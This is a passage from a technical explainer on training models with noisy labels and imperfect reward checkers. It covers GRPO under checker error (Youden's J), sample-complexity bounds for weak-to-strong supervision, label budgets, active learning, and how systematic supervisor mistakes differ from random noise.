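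An estimate from two points is rough, but the other noise levels fit the same pattern. Rolnick and colleagues found that the number of correct labels needed grows slightly faster than α. The total number of labels is 1+α times as large, so it grows slightly faster than α². They also found a critical amount of data at each noise level, beyond which accuracy soon levelled off, much like the threshold at d/ρ² in the worst-case theory.

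The setup differs slightly from random classification noise because each image appeared once with its correct label and α times with random labels. The 510,000 labels therefore belonged to only 10,000 images. In a check with 2,500 correct labels, putting the random labels on other images made essentially no difference.

### A checker's marks as noisy labels

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to the same question. A checker compares each answer with a key, or runs it if it is a program, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for all the answers to that question, and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards.

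A checker can pass wrong answers or reject right ones. Its true-positive rate is the fraction of right answers that it passes, and its false-positive rate is the fraction of wrong answers that it passes. The difference between them is Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

A right answer earns an average reward equal to the checker's true-positive rate, and a wrong answer earns an average equal to its false-positive rate. The gap between these averages is J, which would be 1 for a perfect checker. Training depends on this gap because subtracting the group average removes any reward that right and wrong answers earn alike. If the checker errs on both kinds of answer at the same rate η, J equals ρ.

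A checker can be accurate and still have a J of zero. If a model solves 13% of its problems, a checker that rejects everything is right 87% of the time.

When the two error rates differ, J alone doesn't determine how informative a mark is. Suppose a checker passes one right answer in 50 and never passes a wrong one. Its J is 0.02, the same as for marks that are 51% accurate. But each pass proves that the answer is right, and the checker needs to see only about 1/J right answers to pass one. Learning takes more answers, on the order of 1/J², when the checker also passes a substantial share of wrong answers, because a pass is then only weak evidence that an answer is right.

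### A model in which speed is proportional to J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random checking errors affect GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, p is the probability that the language model answers a given question wrongly. Training changes it at the rate

−a × (J/σ) × [p(1−p)]²,

where a is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J/σ is the average gap between right and wrong answers after GRPO has rescaled the rewards. The factor p(1−p) is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because training then has little to compare.

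If J is positive, however small, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, the model gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J stays positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

Near J = 0, with equal error rates, σ is close to one half. Solving the equation then shows that going from 50% to 95% right answers takes about 1.5/J times as many steps as with a perfect checker, and going from 50% to 99% takes about 2.7/J times as many. The last errors are slow to disappear because σ no longer shrinks as the answers become uniformly right, so GRPO stops magnifying the few remaining differences. If marks are 51% accurate, J is 0.02, and reaching 95% takes about 75 times as many steps, while the 1/ρ² rule gives 2,500 times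 as many labels.

### Why the model gives 1/J and not 1/J²

The two figures count different things. Rad and colleagues' equation assumes that every step moves the model by exactly its average amount, as if each step used an unlimited number of marked answers. A real step that uses n marked answers has an average movement proportional to aJ and a random error proportional to a/√n. The random error doesn't shrink as J does, because GRPO rescales the rewards to the same spread however noisy they are.

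Over T steps, the average movements add up to aJT. The random errors partly cancel, so they add up to only a√(T/n). Ignoring constants, this leads to two requirements:

- To move the model a given distance, aJT has to reach a fixed value. For a given step size, the number of steps T grows as 1/J.
- For the progress to exceed the random error, JT has to be larger than √(T/n). The total number of marked answers, nT, therefore has to exceed 1/J².

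The averaged equation contains only the first requirement. Suppose J falls from 1 to 0.02. Fifty times as many steps would cover the same distance, but the accumulated random error would be about seven times as large. To bring the error back to its original level, the developer could use 50 times as many answers in each step, or 2,500 times as many answers in total. Or the developer could keep the same number of answers per step and take 2,500 times as many steps, each a fiftieth of the original size.

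A training run with many answers per step may therefore slow down only as 1/J while the noise is moderate. As J gets closer to zero, the second requirement becomes the limiting one. Rad and colleagues compare the random error to genetic drift, the chance changes that occur alongside natural selection in small populations. They estimate that the error shrinks as one over the square root of the group size, but their result about speed does not include it.

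Rolnick and colleagues had seen both effects with images. Larger batches made their networks more robust to noise, and smaller step sizes worked better as the noise rose. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by training on the exact average of the loss over all possible random labels. Accuracy then no longer fell as α increased, because without sampling error the noise only made the gradient smaller, as in the earlier argument about training losses.

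The square also appears when somebody has to measure J. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that estimating J to within a relative error r, with failure probability δ, takes at most

2 ln(4/δ) / (r²J²)

right answers and the same number of wrong ones. They used 747 of each, which guarantees an estimate within about 0.11 of the true value with 95% confidence. That was enough for the two mathematics checkers they measured, whose estimated J was 0.46 and 0.59. For a checker with a J of 0.1, the same guarantee could not rule out that its marks were worthless.

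### Training on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a simulated checker flipped verdicts at random, independently for each answer. Every run lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. The table gives the percentage of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

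| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The gains were roughly proportional to J, as expected early in training if speed is proportional to J. At J = 0.7 the model made 73% of the gain it made with perfect marks, and the two runs at J = 0.3 averaged 31%. At J = 0 the model hardly changed.

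The two settings with J = 0.3 give different results because σ differs. When most answers are wrong and the checker never passes a wrong one, rewards are rare and σ is small, so GRPO magnifies each reward. At the model's starting accuracy, the equation predicts that learning begins more than twice as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. The measured gain was 1.8 times as large with the false negatives.

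The run at J = −0.1 is harder to explain. The model lost nearly all of its ability in the same number of steps, although the reward gap was only a third as large as at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have begun writing answers over the length limit. The software scored these as zero, which would have pushed J further down.

The experiment supports the prediction that learning changes direction at J = 0. It doesn't show whether noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones, because all the runs stopped after two passes. It also can't distinguish 1/J from 1/J², because every run used the same number of marked answers.

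### Mathematics with 40% of questions flipped

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checking errors. It concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but the losses it reports vary greatly.

One of the smallest comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the rewards of all the model's answers to a random 40% of questions, so J was 0.2. The model started at about 5% on MATH-500, a standard test, and its best score was 72.02%, against 75.85% with correct rewards. At a flip rate of 50%, the model failed to learn.

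The result is weaker evidence about label noise than it seems. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking any answers, and the score still peaked at 70.21% before declining. Most of the rise from 5% therefore didn't require information about which answers were right. They suggest that the model had learned to reason before this training, and that the rewards only made it use that ability more often.

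Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues gave completely random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, random rewards should produce no systematic gain. The effect was weak or absent in other model families, and researchers still disagree about its cause. One possibility is that the model had already seen the test questions, since it could complete more than half of them from their opening part.

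A high score under heavy noise therefore doesn't prove that a model extracted the information from the marks. A better test would use a task on which random rewards don't improve the model, as in Rad and colleagues' run at J = 0.

### Flipping one answer or the whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared different ways of flipping the marks. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it on 90 others by the share of tests its programs passed. When they reversed the marks for all of a problem's answers together, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20%. It was two points below the clean result at 30%, and dropped substantially at rates of 40% and above. These averages are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain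 of 1.8.

At a rate of 10%, flipping marks separately, by individual answer or individual test result, lowered the peak score by 3.0 to 4.6 points across two models, while flipping whole groups lowered it by about one point or less. Most of these settings had only one or two runs.

The way GRPO compares answers helps explain the difference. Flipping all the rewards in a group together reverses every comparison, so the average update is multiplied by 1−2η. If all the answers are right, their rewards stay equal after the flip, and the group has no effect on training. Flipping rewards separately can create false differences in such a group. With eight right answers and a flip rate of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one is marked wrong. If exactly one is, GRPO gives it a score of about −2.6 and makes a correct answer less likely. As the model improves, more groups contain only right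 answers, so more of the updates consist of noise.

Lv and colleagues had argued the opposite, that flipping answers separately would only slow training and hardly affect the final result, so they flipped whole questions. Their training method did not compare answers within a group as GRPO does, so the two results may not conflict. But neither whole-group experiment matches the independent flips of the 1988 theory, because the marks on one question are all right or all wrong together, even though marks on different questions are independent.

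### Why the same noise can cost 0.2 points or 27

El Mansouri and colleagues reported the largest losses. They trained several small models on mathematics, flipping each answer's mark separately, and these random errors lowered the models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The amount of noise explains only part of that range. At the same error rates (J = 0.3), Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points on a mathematics test and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4.

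Noise lowers final scores partly because training budgets are fixed. If noise triples the training time needed and every run stops after the same number of steps, the noisy run will finish with a lower score even if it would have caught up later. The size of the gap depends on when training stops, and it is smaller on tasks the model learns early than on harder ones, because the noisy run has more time to catch up.

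Regularisation can make the loss of accuracy permanent. Developers often add a penalty that grows with the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point. Noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training then settles at a lower accuracy than with clean rewards, and Rad and colleagues' equation gives the same result when it includes the penalty.

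The effect is easiest to calculate when training doesn't divide the rewards by their standard deviation. The penalty then lets the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of exp(J/β), where β is the penalty's strength. Suppose this takes a model from 50% to 95% right answers with a perfect checker. With J = 0.3 it would stop at 71%, and with J = 0.1 at 57%. More steps or more data would not raise these figures, but reducing β in proportion to J would bring them back to 95%.

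El Mansouri and colleagues' runs included such a penalty but not clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised the result under noise by about six points, so the training setup may account for part of the drop in performance.

The model's starting ability also matters. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 fell to zero at a flip rate of 30%, even though J was still 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. They attribute the failure to the model's weaker reasoning.

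Rad and colleagues' equation suggests how weakness and noise might combine. Training can only reinforce right answers that the model already produces. At J = 0.4, a model that is right 5% of the time improves more than 25 times as slowly as one that is right half the time. With progress that slow, random errors in the updates could eliminate the few right answers before training has made them common. Once the model stops producing them, the rewards can't bring them back. The averaged equation rules this out because it has no random errors. (A low initial test score doesn't always mean low ability, however. Qwen2.5-7B also started at about 5%.)

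### Between 40% and 50%

The 1/ρ² rule makes its most distinctive predictions at flip rates just below one half, but few results exist there. Lv and colleagues tested nothing between 40% and 50%, and Rad and colleagues' table has no entries between J = 0.3 and zero. El Mansouri and colleagues tested two models at J = 0.1, which corresponds to an equal flip rate of 45%. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems solved in their main series of runs.

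| J | Equal flip rate with the same J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 0.8 | 10% | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

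The corrected runs apply Natarajan and colleagues' method to rewards. Because these runs did not divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every difference between rewards by 1/J. This restores the average update, so the penalty no longer lowers the endpoint, but it also magnifies the random error, as it does with labels.

If the average update were all that mattered, the corrected runs should have matched the clean ones. When J was 0.5 or more, they came within about four points of the clean runs or beat them. At J = 0.1, they fell short by 18 points for Qwen and 27 for Llama. Sampling error would produce a shortfall that grows as J shrinks, so this is the closest these experiments come to showing the effect that the 1/J calculation leaves out.

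The evidence is still limited. At J = 0.7, Llama scored five points higher with corrected noisy rewards than with perfect ones, so something other than the noise also changes the results by several points. Under the 1/ρ² rule, training at J = 0.1 would require a hundred times as many marked answers, but these runs kept the number fixed. Measuring the exponent would require increasing the number of answers at each noise level until the model reached the same accuracy, as Rolnick and colleagues did with digits.

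## How many weak labels would a strong student need if the mistakes were independent?

If a weak supervisor's mistakes were independent coin flips, the bounds for random classification noise would give a budget for training a strong student. The student would need about

n = d / (ερ²)

weak labels, where d measures how much it still has to learn, ε is the true error it may end up with, and ρ is the supervisor's label correlation. The formula sets all constants to one and ignores logarithms. With ε = 0.1, so that the student must be right on 90% of new inputs, it gives:

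| Supervisor accuracy | ρ | Labels if d = 100 | Labels if d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25,000 | 2.5 million |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2.5 million | 250 million |
| 50.1% | 0.002 | 250 million | 25 billion |

A person who labels one example every ten seconds could produce 100,000 labels in about seven working weeks. At that speed, 2.5 million labels would take three and a half working years, and 250 million would take about 350 working years.

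These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. When the noise rate is near one half, Gentile and Helmbold's general lower bound is about a thirtieth of the formula's value. The sharper guarantee for minimum disagreement is about 1.4 times the formula's value for a class of 2¹⁰⁰ rules with δ = 0.05. Some classes also need a logarithmic factor, which Hanneke showed how to identify, but at ε = 0.1 the natural log of 1/ε is only 2.3.

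### The least accurate supervisor that will do

A developer may have a fixed number of labels and want to know how good the supervisor has to be. Solving the formula for accuracy gives

minimum accuracy = ½ + ½√(d/(εn)).

With a million labels, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the square root is 0.032, so the supervisor must label about 51.6% of examples correctly.

| Weak labels | Minimum accuracy if d = 100 | Minimum accuracy if d = 10,000 |
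|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 65.8% | not enough even with clean labels |
| 100,000 | 55% | 100% |
| 1 million | 51.6% | 65.8% |
| 10 million | 50.5% | 55% |
| 100 million | 50.2% | 51.6% |

With a hundred times as many labels, the supervisor's margin over chance can be a tenth as large. A supervisor below the minimum accuracy can still be useful, because the student's error rises gradually as the supervisor's accuracy falls. With a million labels at 51% accuracy and d = 100, the formula gives a true error of 0.25, so the student would be right on about three quarters of new inputs.

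### What a stronger student changes

The student's ability enters the formula only through d. A model that learned a lot about the subject during pretraining has fewer possibilities left to sort out, so its d is smaller. A better student doesn't change ρ, which describes the supervisor's labels. A student with d = 100 and a supervisor that is right 50.5% of the time needs 10 million labels, as many as a student with d = 10,000 and a supervisor that is right 55% of the time.

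The student's ability also helps only up to a point. Suppose the student has narrowed the task down to two rules that differ on a tenth of all inputs. With δ = 0.05, choosing between them still takes about 68,000 weak labels if the labels are 51% accurate, and 6.8 million if they are 50.1% accurate.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, give some evidence that larger models need fewer labels. They fine-tuned three models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Training on 256 or even 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew, but did not reliably do so for Llama-3 8B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten labels. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains its models differently and may have its own optimisations.

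### Estimating d for a fine-tuned model

For a flat boundary, d is one more than the number of input features. Using a neural network's number of parameters as d gives absurdly high label counts. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned all 395 million parameters of a model that picks an answer from a list of options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. The model reached 86.9% accuracy on new questions after training on 2,818 labelled examples. If d were 395 million, the formula would require about 3 billion labelled examples.

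Counting only the parameters that training adjusts doesn't help much either. Developers often freeze a model and train a small add-on called an adapter. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) lists adapters with 196, 2.5 million and 81 million trainable parameters. At 51% accuracy and ε = 0.1, the estimate would be 5 million labels for the smallest adapter and 2 trillion for the largest.

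A better approach is to look for the smallest number of parameters that is enough for the task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did this for several language models:

1. Freeze the pretrained weights.
2. Choose a fixed random rule that turns a short list of numbers into a change to all the weights.
3. Train only the numbers on the list.
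4. Repeat with lists of different lengths, and find the shortest one that gives 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning.

They called this length the intrinsic dimension. The table gives their estimates for two yes-or-no tasks. In MRPC the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QQP whether two questions do. The last two columns show the formula's results for these estimates with ε = 0.1.

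| Model | MRPC | QQP | Labels at 51% accuracy, MRPC | Labels at 51% accuracy, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 | 40 million | 200 million |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 | 26 million | 30 million |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 | 22 million | 22 million |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 | 5 million | 19 million |

Larger models generally had a lower intrinsic dimension, and further pretraining lowered it too. This fits the idea that a strong student has less to learn. But the estimates are crude. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that random changes to the weights are an inefficient way to solve a task, so the true dimension is probably much lower. On the other hand, the 90% target is lenient, which lowers the estimates. If ordinary fine-tuning is 85% accurate, a list only has to reach 76.5%.

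The number of trained parameters can bound a VC dimension, though it is not one either. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, p of them can produce at most 2^(16p) different rules, so d is at most 16p. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adjusting 13 such numbers. For any yes-or-no task learned this way, d would be at most 16 × 13 = 208. However, this worked only with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well, and training on weak labels is usually supervised.

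The number of parameters that must be trained also depends on how the training solutions are written. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K problems with solutions in different styles and recorded the smallest adapter that reached a fixed training accuracy. That adapter had 5.2 billion parameters when the solutions gave only the final answer, and 1.5 million when they were short programs that computed it. Even the smaller figure is over 100,000 times the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues needed on the same problems, although they used a different model, adapter and training method. Prasad and colleagues rely on the ranking of the styles, not the absolute numbers.

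To set a budget, it is probably safer to estimate d from a small pilot with clean labels, where the formula becomes d = εn. Khan and Misri's model had an error of 13.1% after 2,818 examples, which gives a d of about 370. After 564 examples the error was 20.2%, which gives about 110. The estimates differ because the error fell more slowly than the formula assumes, and many of the questions had more than two options. Both are around a million times smaller than the parameter count. A developer should take d from a pilot whose accuracy is close to the target.

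A developer can also reduce d on purpose. With a million labels at 51% accuracy and ε = 0.1, the formula limits d to 40. In *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical analysis of weak-to-strong training, a penalty on large weights makes the student largely ignore features that vary little between inputs, which gives it a low effective dimension even if it has many features. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) similarly found that when simple classifiers were trained on the internal features of language models, the best ones used fewer feature dimensions when the training labels were noisier. Reducing d too far may leave no good rule among the candidates.

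### Labelling the same inputs again

Instead of labelling new inputs, the developer could get several labels for each input and take a majority vote. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, compare the two approaches for a crowd of workers with different noise rates. If η̄ is the crowd's average noise rate, labelling each input once takes order

d log(1/δ) / (ε(1−2η̄)²)

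labels. The other baseline takes the number of inputs that would be enough with clean labels and buys enough votes to get every one of them right. This has the same order, but with an extra logarithmic factor.

That factor can be large. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, clean labels for 1,000 inputs would be enough. If each vote is 51% accurate, each input needs about 38,000 votes for a 95% chance that all 1,000 majorities are right. The total is 38 million labels, compared with 2.5 million when each label goes to a new input. The difference comes from requiring every training label to be correct, which the student doesn't need.

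Small votes waste labels as well. Near chance, a majority of three correlates with the true label about 1.5 times as strongly as a single label does, so it is worth 1.5² = 2.25 single labels but uses three. As votes get larger, their value falls towards 64% of the labels used. Labels are wasted because a majority vote gives the same result for a 2–1 split as for 3–0, losing information that a student would keep by training on all three labels separately.

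In practice, repeated labelling can still be the better choice. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) proved that labelling many examples once is better if the workers' quality is above a threshold, which leaves open what to do with very poor workers. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) added noise to images of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more important, relative to labelling new ones, as the noise increased. This is probably because a flexible network can memorise wrong labels, and voting removes many of them before training.

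All of this assumes that each new label's error is independent of the others. Heinecke and Reyzin assume that a worker who sees the same input twice gives the same answer, so the votes have to come from different workers. Similarly, if a weak model always gives the same answer to the same question, asking it again doesn't provide another independent vote.

### Finding the better labellers

Heinecke and Reyzin's own method saves labels by identifying good workers. First, many workers label a small set of inputs, and a majority vote establishes the true labels. The developer then scores each worker against those labels. The best worker, or a group of the best, labels the main training set, with one label per input.

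Suppose a crowd of 1,000 workers has an average accuracy of 55%, and one of them is right 95% of the time. If everyone labels the same 50 inputs, the majority label for each input is right with a probability of about 99.9%. Scored against these majority labels, the expert should get 47 or 48 out of 50, while workers at 55% are unlikely to get more than 40. Finding the expert this way takes 50,000 labels. If d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the expert then needs to label about 123,000 inputs, bringing the total to about 173,000 labels. Random members of the crowd would need to provide 10 million.

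The number of labels needed for the first step still depends on the crowd's average noise rate, growing as 1/(1−2η̄)², but it doesn't depend on d/ε. The number needed for the main step depends on the best worker's noise rate instead of the average. When ε is small, the d/ε term accounts for the largest share of the labels, so a reduction in the main step matters most.

If the best worker is also near chance, the method doesn't help. The number of labels needed for the first two steps then depends on both noise rates, and it grows as 1/ρ⁴ when every worker has the same ρ. At 51% accuracy, 1/ρ⁴ is 6.25 million. A developer with only one weak supervisor can't use the method to choose a better one.

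### Choosing which inputs to label

Once a student has a fairly good rule, most random examples add little information, because the remaining candidate rules label them the same way. In active learning, the student picks the inputs to be labelled. For example, if the rule labels every number above some cutoff as + and the labels are clean, the student can find the cutoff by repeatedly querying the midpoint of the remaining range and discarding half. This takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels instead of 1/ε. With noisy labels, the student has to query each midpoint on the order of 1/ρ² times to get a reliable answer, so the noise factor remains.

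Yan and Zhang (2017), in *Revisiting Perceptron*, achieve the same kind of saving for flat boundaries through the origin when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Their algorithm asks only about inputs in a narrow band near its current boundary. After each round it halves the permitted angle between that boundary and the true one and narrows the band. Up to further logarithmic factors, it needs

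(d/ρ²) ln(1/ε)

labels, and they prove that no active learner can do much better. For d = 100 and 51% accuracy, setting constants to one:

| True error ε | Random inputs, d/(ερ²) | Chosen inputs, (d/ρ²) ln(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 0.01 | 25 million | 1.2 million |
| 0.001 | 250 million | 1.7 million |

The algorithm has to search through unlabelled inputs to find those in the band. The number it searches grows as d/(ρ³ε), which is 125 million for the first row, so the saving in labels is only worthwhile when unlabelled inputs are very easy to obtain.

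For other problems, the number of labels can again grow as 1/ε. If a short + interval might be hidden anywhere on a line, the student has to check about 1/ε places, in whatever order. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, prove that the star number s, which is 2 for cutoffs and infinite for intervals, determines when this happens. In terms of true error, order min(s, d/ε)/ρ² labels are enough in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Flat boundaries in two or more dimensions also have an infinite star number, and Yan and Zhang avoid the worst case only because their inputs are evenly spread.

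Choosing inputs well cannot remove the 1/ρ² factor, because even a relevant label carries only about 0.72ρ² bits. Gentile and Helmbold let the learner ask about any input, including ones it makes up, and base each question on all previous answers. For every class of VC dimension d, there is a distribution of inputs for which the learner still needs on the order of d/ρ² labels. For unions of intervals, it needs on the order of d log(1/ε)/ρ².

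### When clean labels are cheaper

Under the 1/ρ² rule, one clean label replaces 2,500 weak labels at 51% accuracy. When the student has many candidate rules to eliminate, the Chernoff bound for minimum disagreement raises the figure to nearly 2/ρ², or almost 5,000, because one clean contradiction is enough to eliminate a rule. The table gives both figures as a range, along with the highest price worth paying for a weak label if a clean one costs a dollar.

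| Supervisor accuracy | Weak labels per clean label | Highest price for a weak label |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4–7 | 13–25 cents |
| 60% | 25–50 | 2–4 cents |
| 55% | 100–200 | 0.5–1 cent |
| 51% | 2,500–5,000 | 0.02–0.04 cents |
| 50.1% | 250,000–500,000 | 0.0002–0.0004 cents |

When d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the 1,000 clean labels needed would cost $10,000 from a careful expert who charges $10 per label. To match that total, the 2.5 million labels needed at 51% accuracy would have to cost 0.4 cents each.

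Khan and Misri's results allow a rough check of this exchange rate at lower noise. They replaced a random 40% of their 2,818 training labels with other options, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 78.2%. About 60% of their test questions come from tasks with three options, where this noise is equivalent to giving the true label 40% of the time and guessing at random otherwise. So ρ is 0.4, and the training set should be worth 2,818 × 0.4² ≈ 450 clean examples. Based on their runs on clean subsets, accuracy at that size would be about 78%. With 20% of labels replaced, the same calculation gives about 85%, and they measured 83.5%. The agreement may be partly luck, because each noise level had only one run and the runs on small clean subsets had fewer training updates, which may have lowered their accuracy by about two points.

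If mistakes were independent, the exchange rate between weak and clean labels wouldn't depend on how many labels the developer already had, so it would generally be best to spend the whole budget on whichever kind gives more value per dollar. Mallen and Belrose got a different result when the weak labels came from a real model. They priced clean labels at $1 each and weak ones at 10 cents, used a small language model as the weak supervisor, and trained Llama-3 8B first on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three tasks.

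| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best with a small budget, a mixture of weak and clean labels with a medium one, and only clean labels with a large one. Mallen and Belrose explain that weak labels stop helping much once the student has nearly converged on them, so additional money is better spent on clean labels. Buying clean labels for the inputs the student was least sure about raised the result at $257 from 77% to 79% but made no difference at larger budgets.

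If the flips were independent, weak labels would not lose their value in this way, because each additional label would still add evidence for the true rule. More likely, the weak model's mistakes follow a pattern that the student eventually learns.

A student can sometimes learn from weak labels whose mistakes follow a pattern, even when the labels' accuracy is near chance. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) analyses a simplified setting in which a linear supervisor trains on a limited number of clean labels and ends up close to guessing. Although the student is able to copy the supervisor's mistakes exactly, its accuracy goes from chance to nearly perfect with enough weak labels. In some versions of the setting, the same student would stay near chance if trained directly on the supervisor's clean labels, because there are too few of them.

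## What changes when the weak supervisor's mistakes are systematic?

A language model that acts as a weak supervisor usually gives the same answer each time it sees the same input, so its mistakes are systematic rather than random. In the customs post example, with 1,000 equally common types of traveller, two supervisors could each be right 55% of the time. One reports each traveller's true label with probability 0.55. The other follows a fixed rule that labels 550 types correctly and the other 450 incorrectly. The student can give each type any label, and chooses the one the supervisor gave most often for that type.

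| Labels per type | Student's accuracy, coin-flipping supervisor | Student's accuracy, fixed flawed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 25 | 69% | 55% |
| 100 | 84% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 55% |

With one label per type, the two students do equally well. With 1,000 labels per type, the first has nearly recovered the true rule. The second has copied the flawed rule exactly, and its votes are all unanimous, even when they are wrong.

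Whether a mistake acts like random noise also depends on the student's inputs. Suppose a supervisor mislabels every traveller whose passport number ends in 00 to 44, so it always repeats its mistake on the same traveller. If no traveller appears twice and the student's inputs are only hairstyle and nervousness, the labels look exactly like labels with a random noise rate of 0.45, and the 1/ρ² rule applies. If the inputs also include the passport number, the student can learn the mistakes.

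### When more labels favour the truth

Let η(x) be the probability that the label on input x is wrong, and compare the true rule c with a wrong rule h. Only labels on inputs where the two rules differ affect the comparison. Such a label contradicts h with probability 1−η(x) and c with probability η(x). So

disagreement rate of h − disagreement rate of c = P(h ≠ c) × average of 1−2η(x) over the inputs where h and c differ.

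With enough examples, h fits the supervisor's labels worse than the true rule c does only if the average of 1−2η(x) over the inputs where h and c differ is positive. With random classification noise, 1−2η(x) is ρ everywhere, so c always fits better, and its error rate on the labels is lower by ρ times h's true error. With a fixed flawed rule, η(x) is always 0 or 1, so the average is positive only if the supervisor is right on more than half of those inputs. When h is the supervisor's own rule, the average is −1.

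If the student can choose a rule that would, in the long run, agree with the supervisor's labels more often than the true rule does, then more labels make it more likely that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements will rule out the true one.

In the two-input example from 1988, input a appears a tenth of the time and 60% of its labels are wrong, against 48% for b. The rule that gets only a wrong disagrees with 47.2% of the labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 49.2%, which matches the formula's 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02. With 100 labels, the majority label is wrong on a about 73% of the time and right on b about 65% of the time, so the student is right about 61% of the time on average. With 10,000 labels, it almost certainly gets b right and a wrong, and its accuracy settles at 90%. More labels therefore help a great deal, but they also make the mistake on a more certain. Angluin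 and Laird contrast their goal of finding the correct rule with that of Vapnik, whose similar procedure looks for the rule that best describes the labels, and in this example the two goals lead to different rules.

If a student can represent any rule, its long-run accuracy is the share of inputs on which the supervisor is right more than half the time. That share can vary widely when the supervisor's overall accuracy is close to chance. At 51% accuracy, the share is 100% if the supervisor is right 51% of the time on every input, but barely over 2% if it is always right on those inputs and right slightly less than half the time on the rest. In general, the lowest possible share is ρ, so a supervisor with 90% accuracy guarantees the student at least 80%.

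Small biases also matter more near chance. If a supervisor is right 90% of the time overall, its accuracy on some group of inputs has to fall by more than 40 percentage points before most of its labels there are wrong. For a supervisor that is right 51% of the time, a drop of just over one point is enough.

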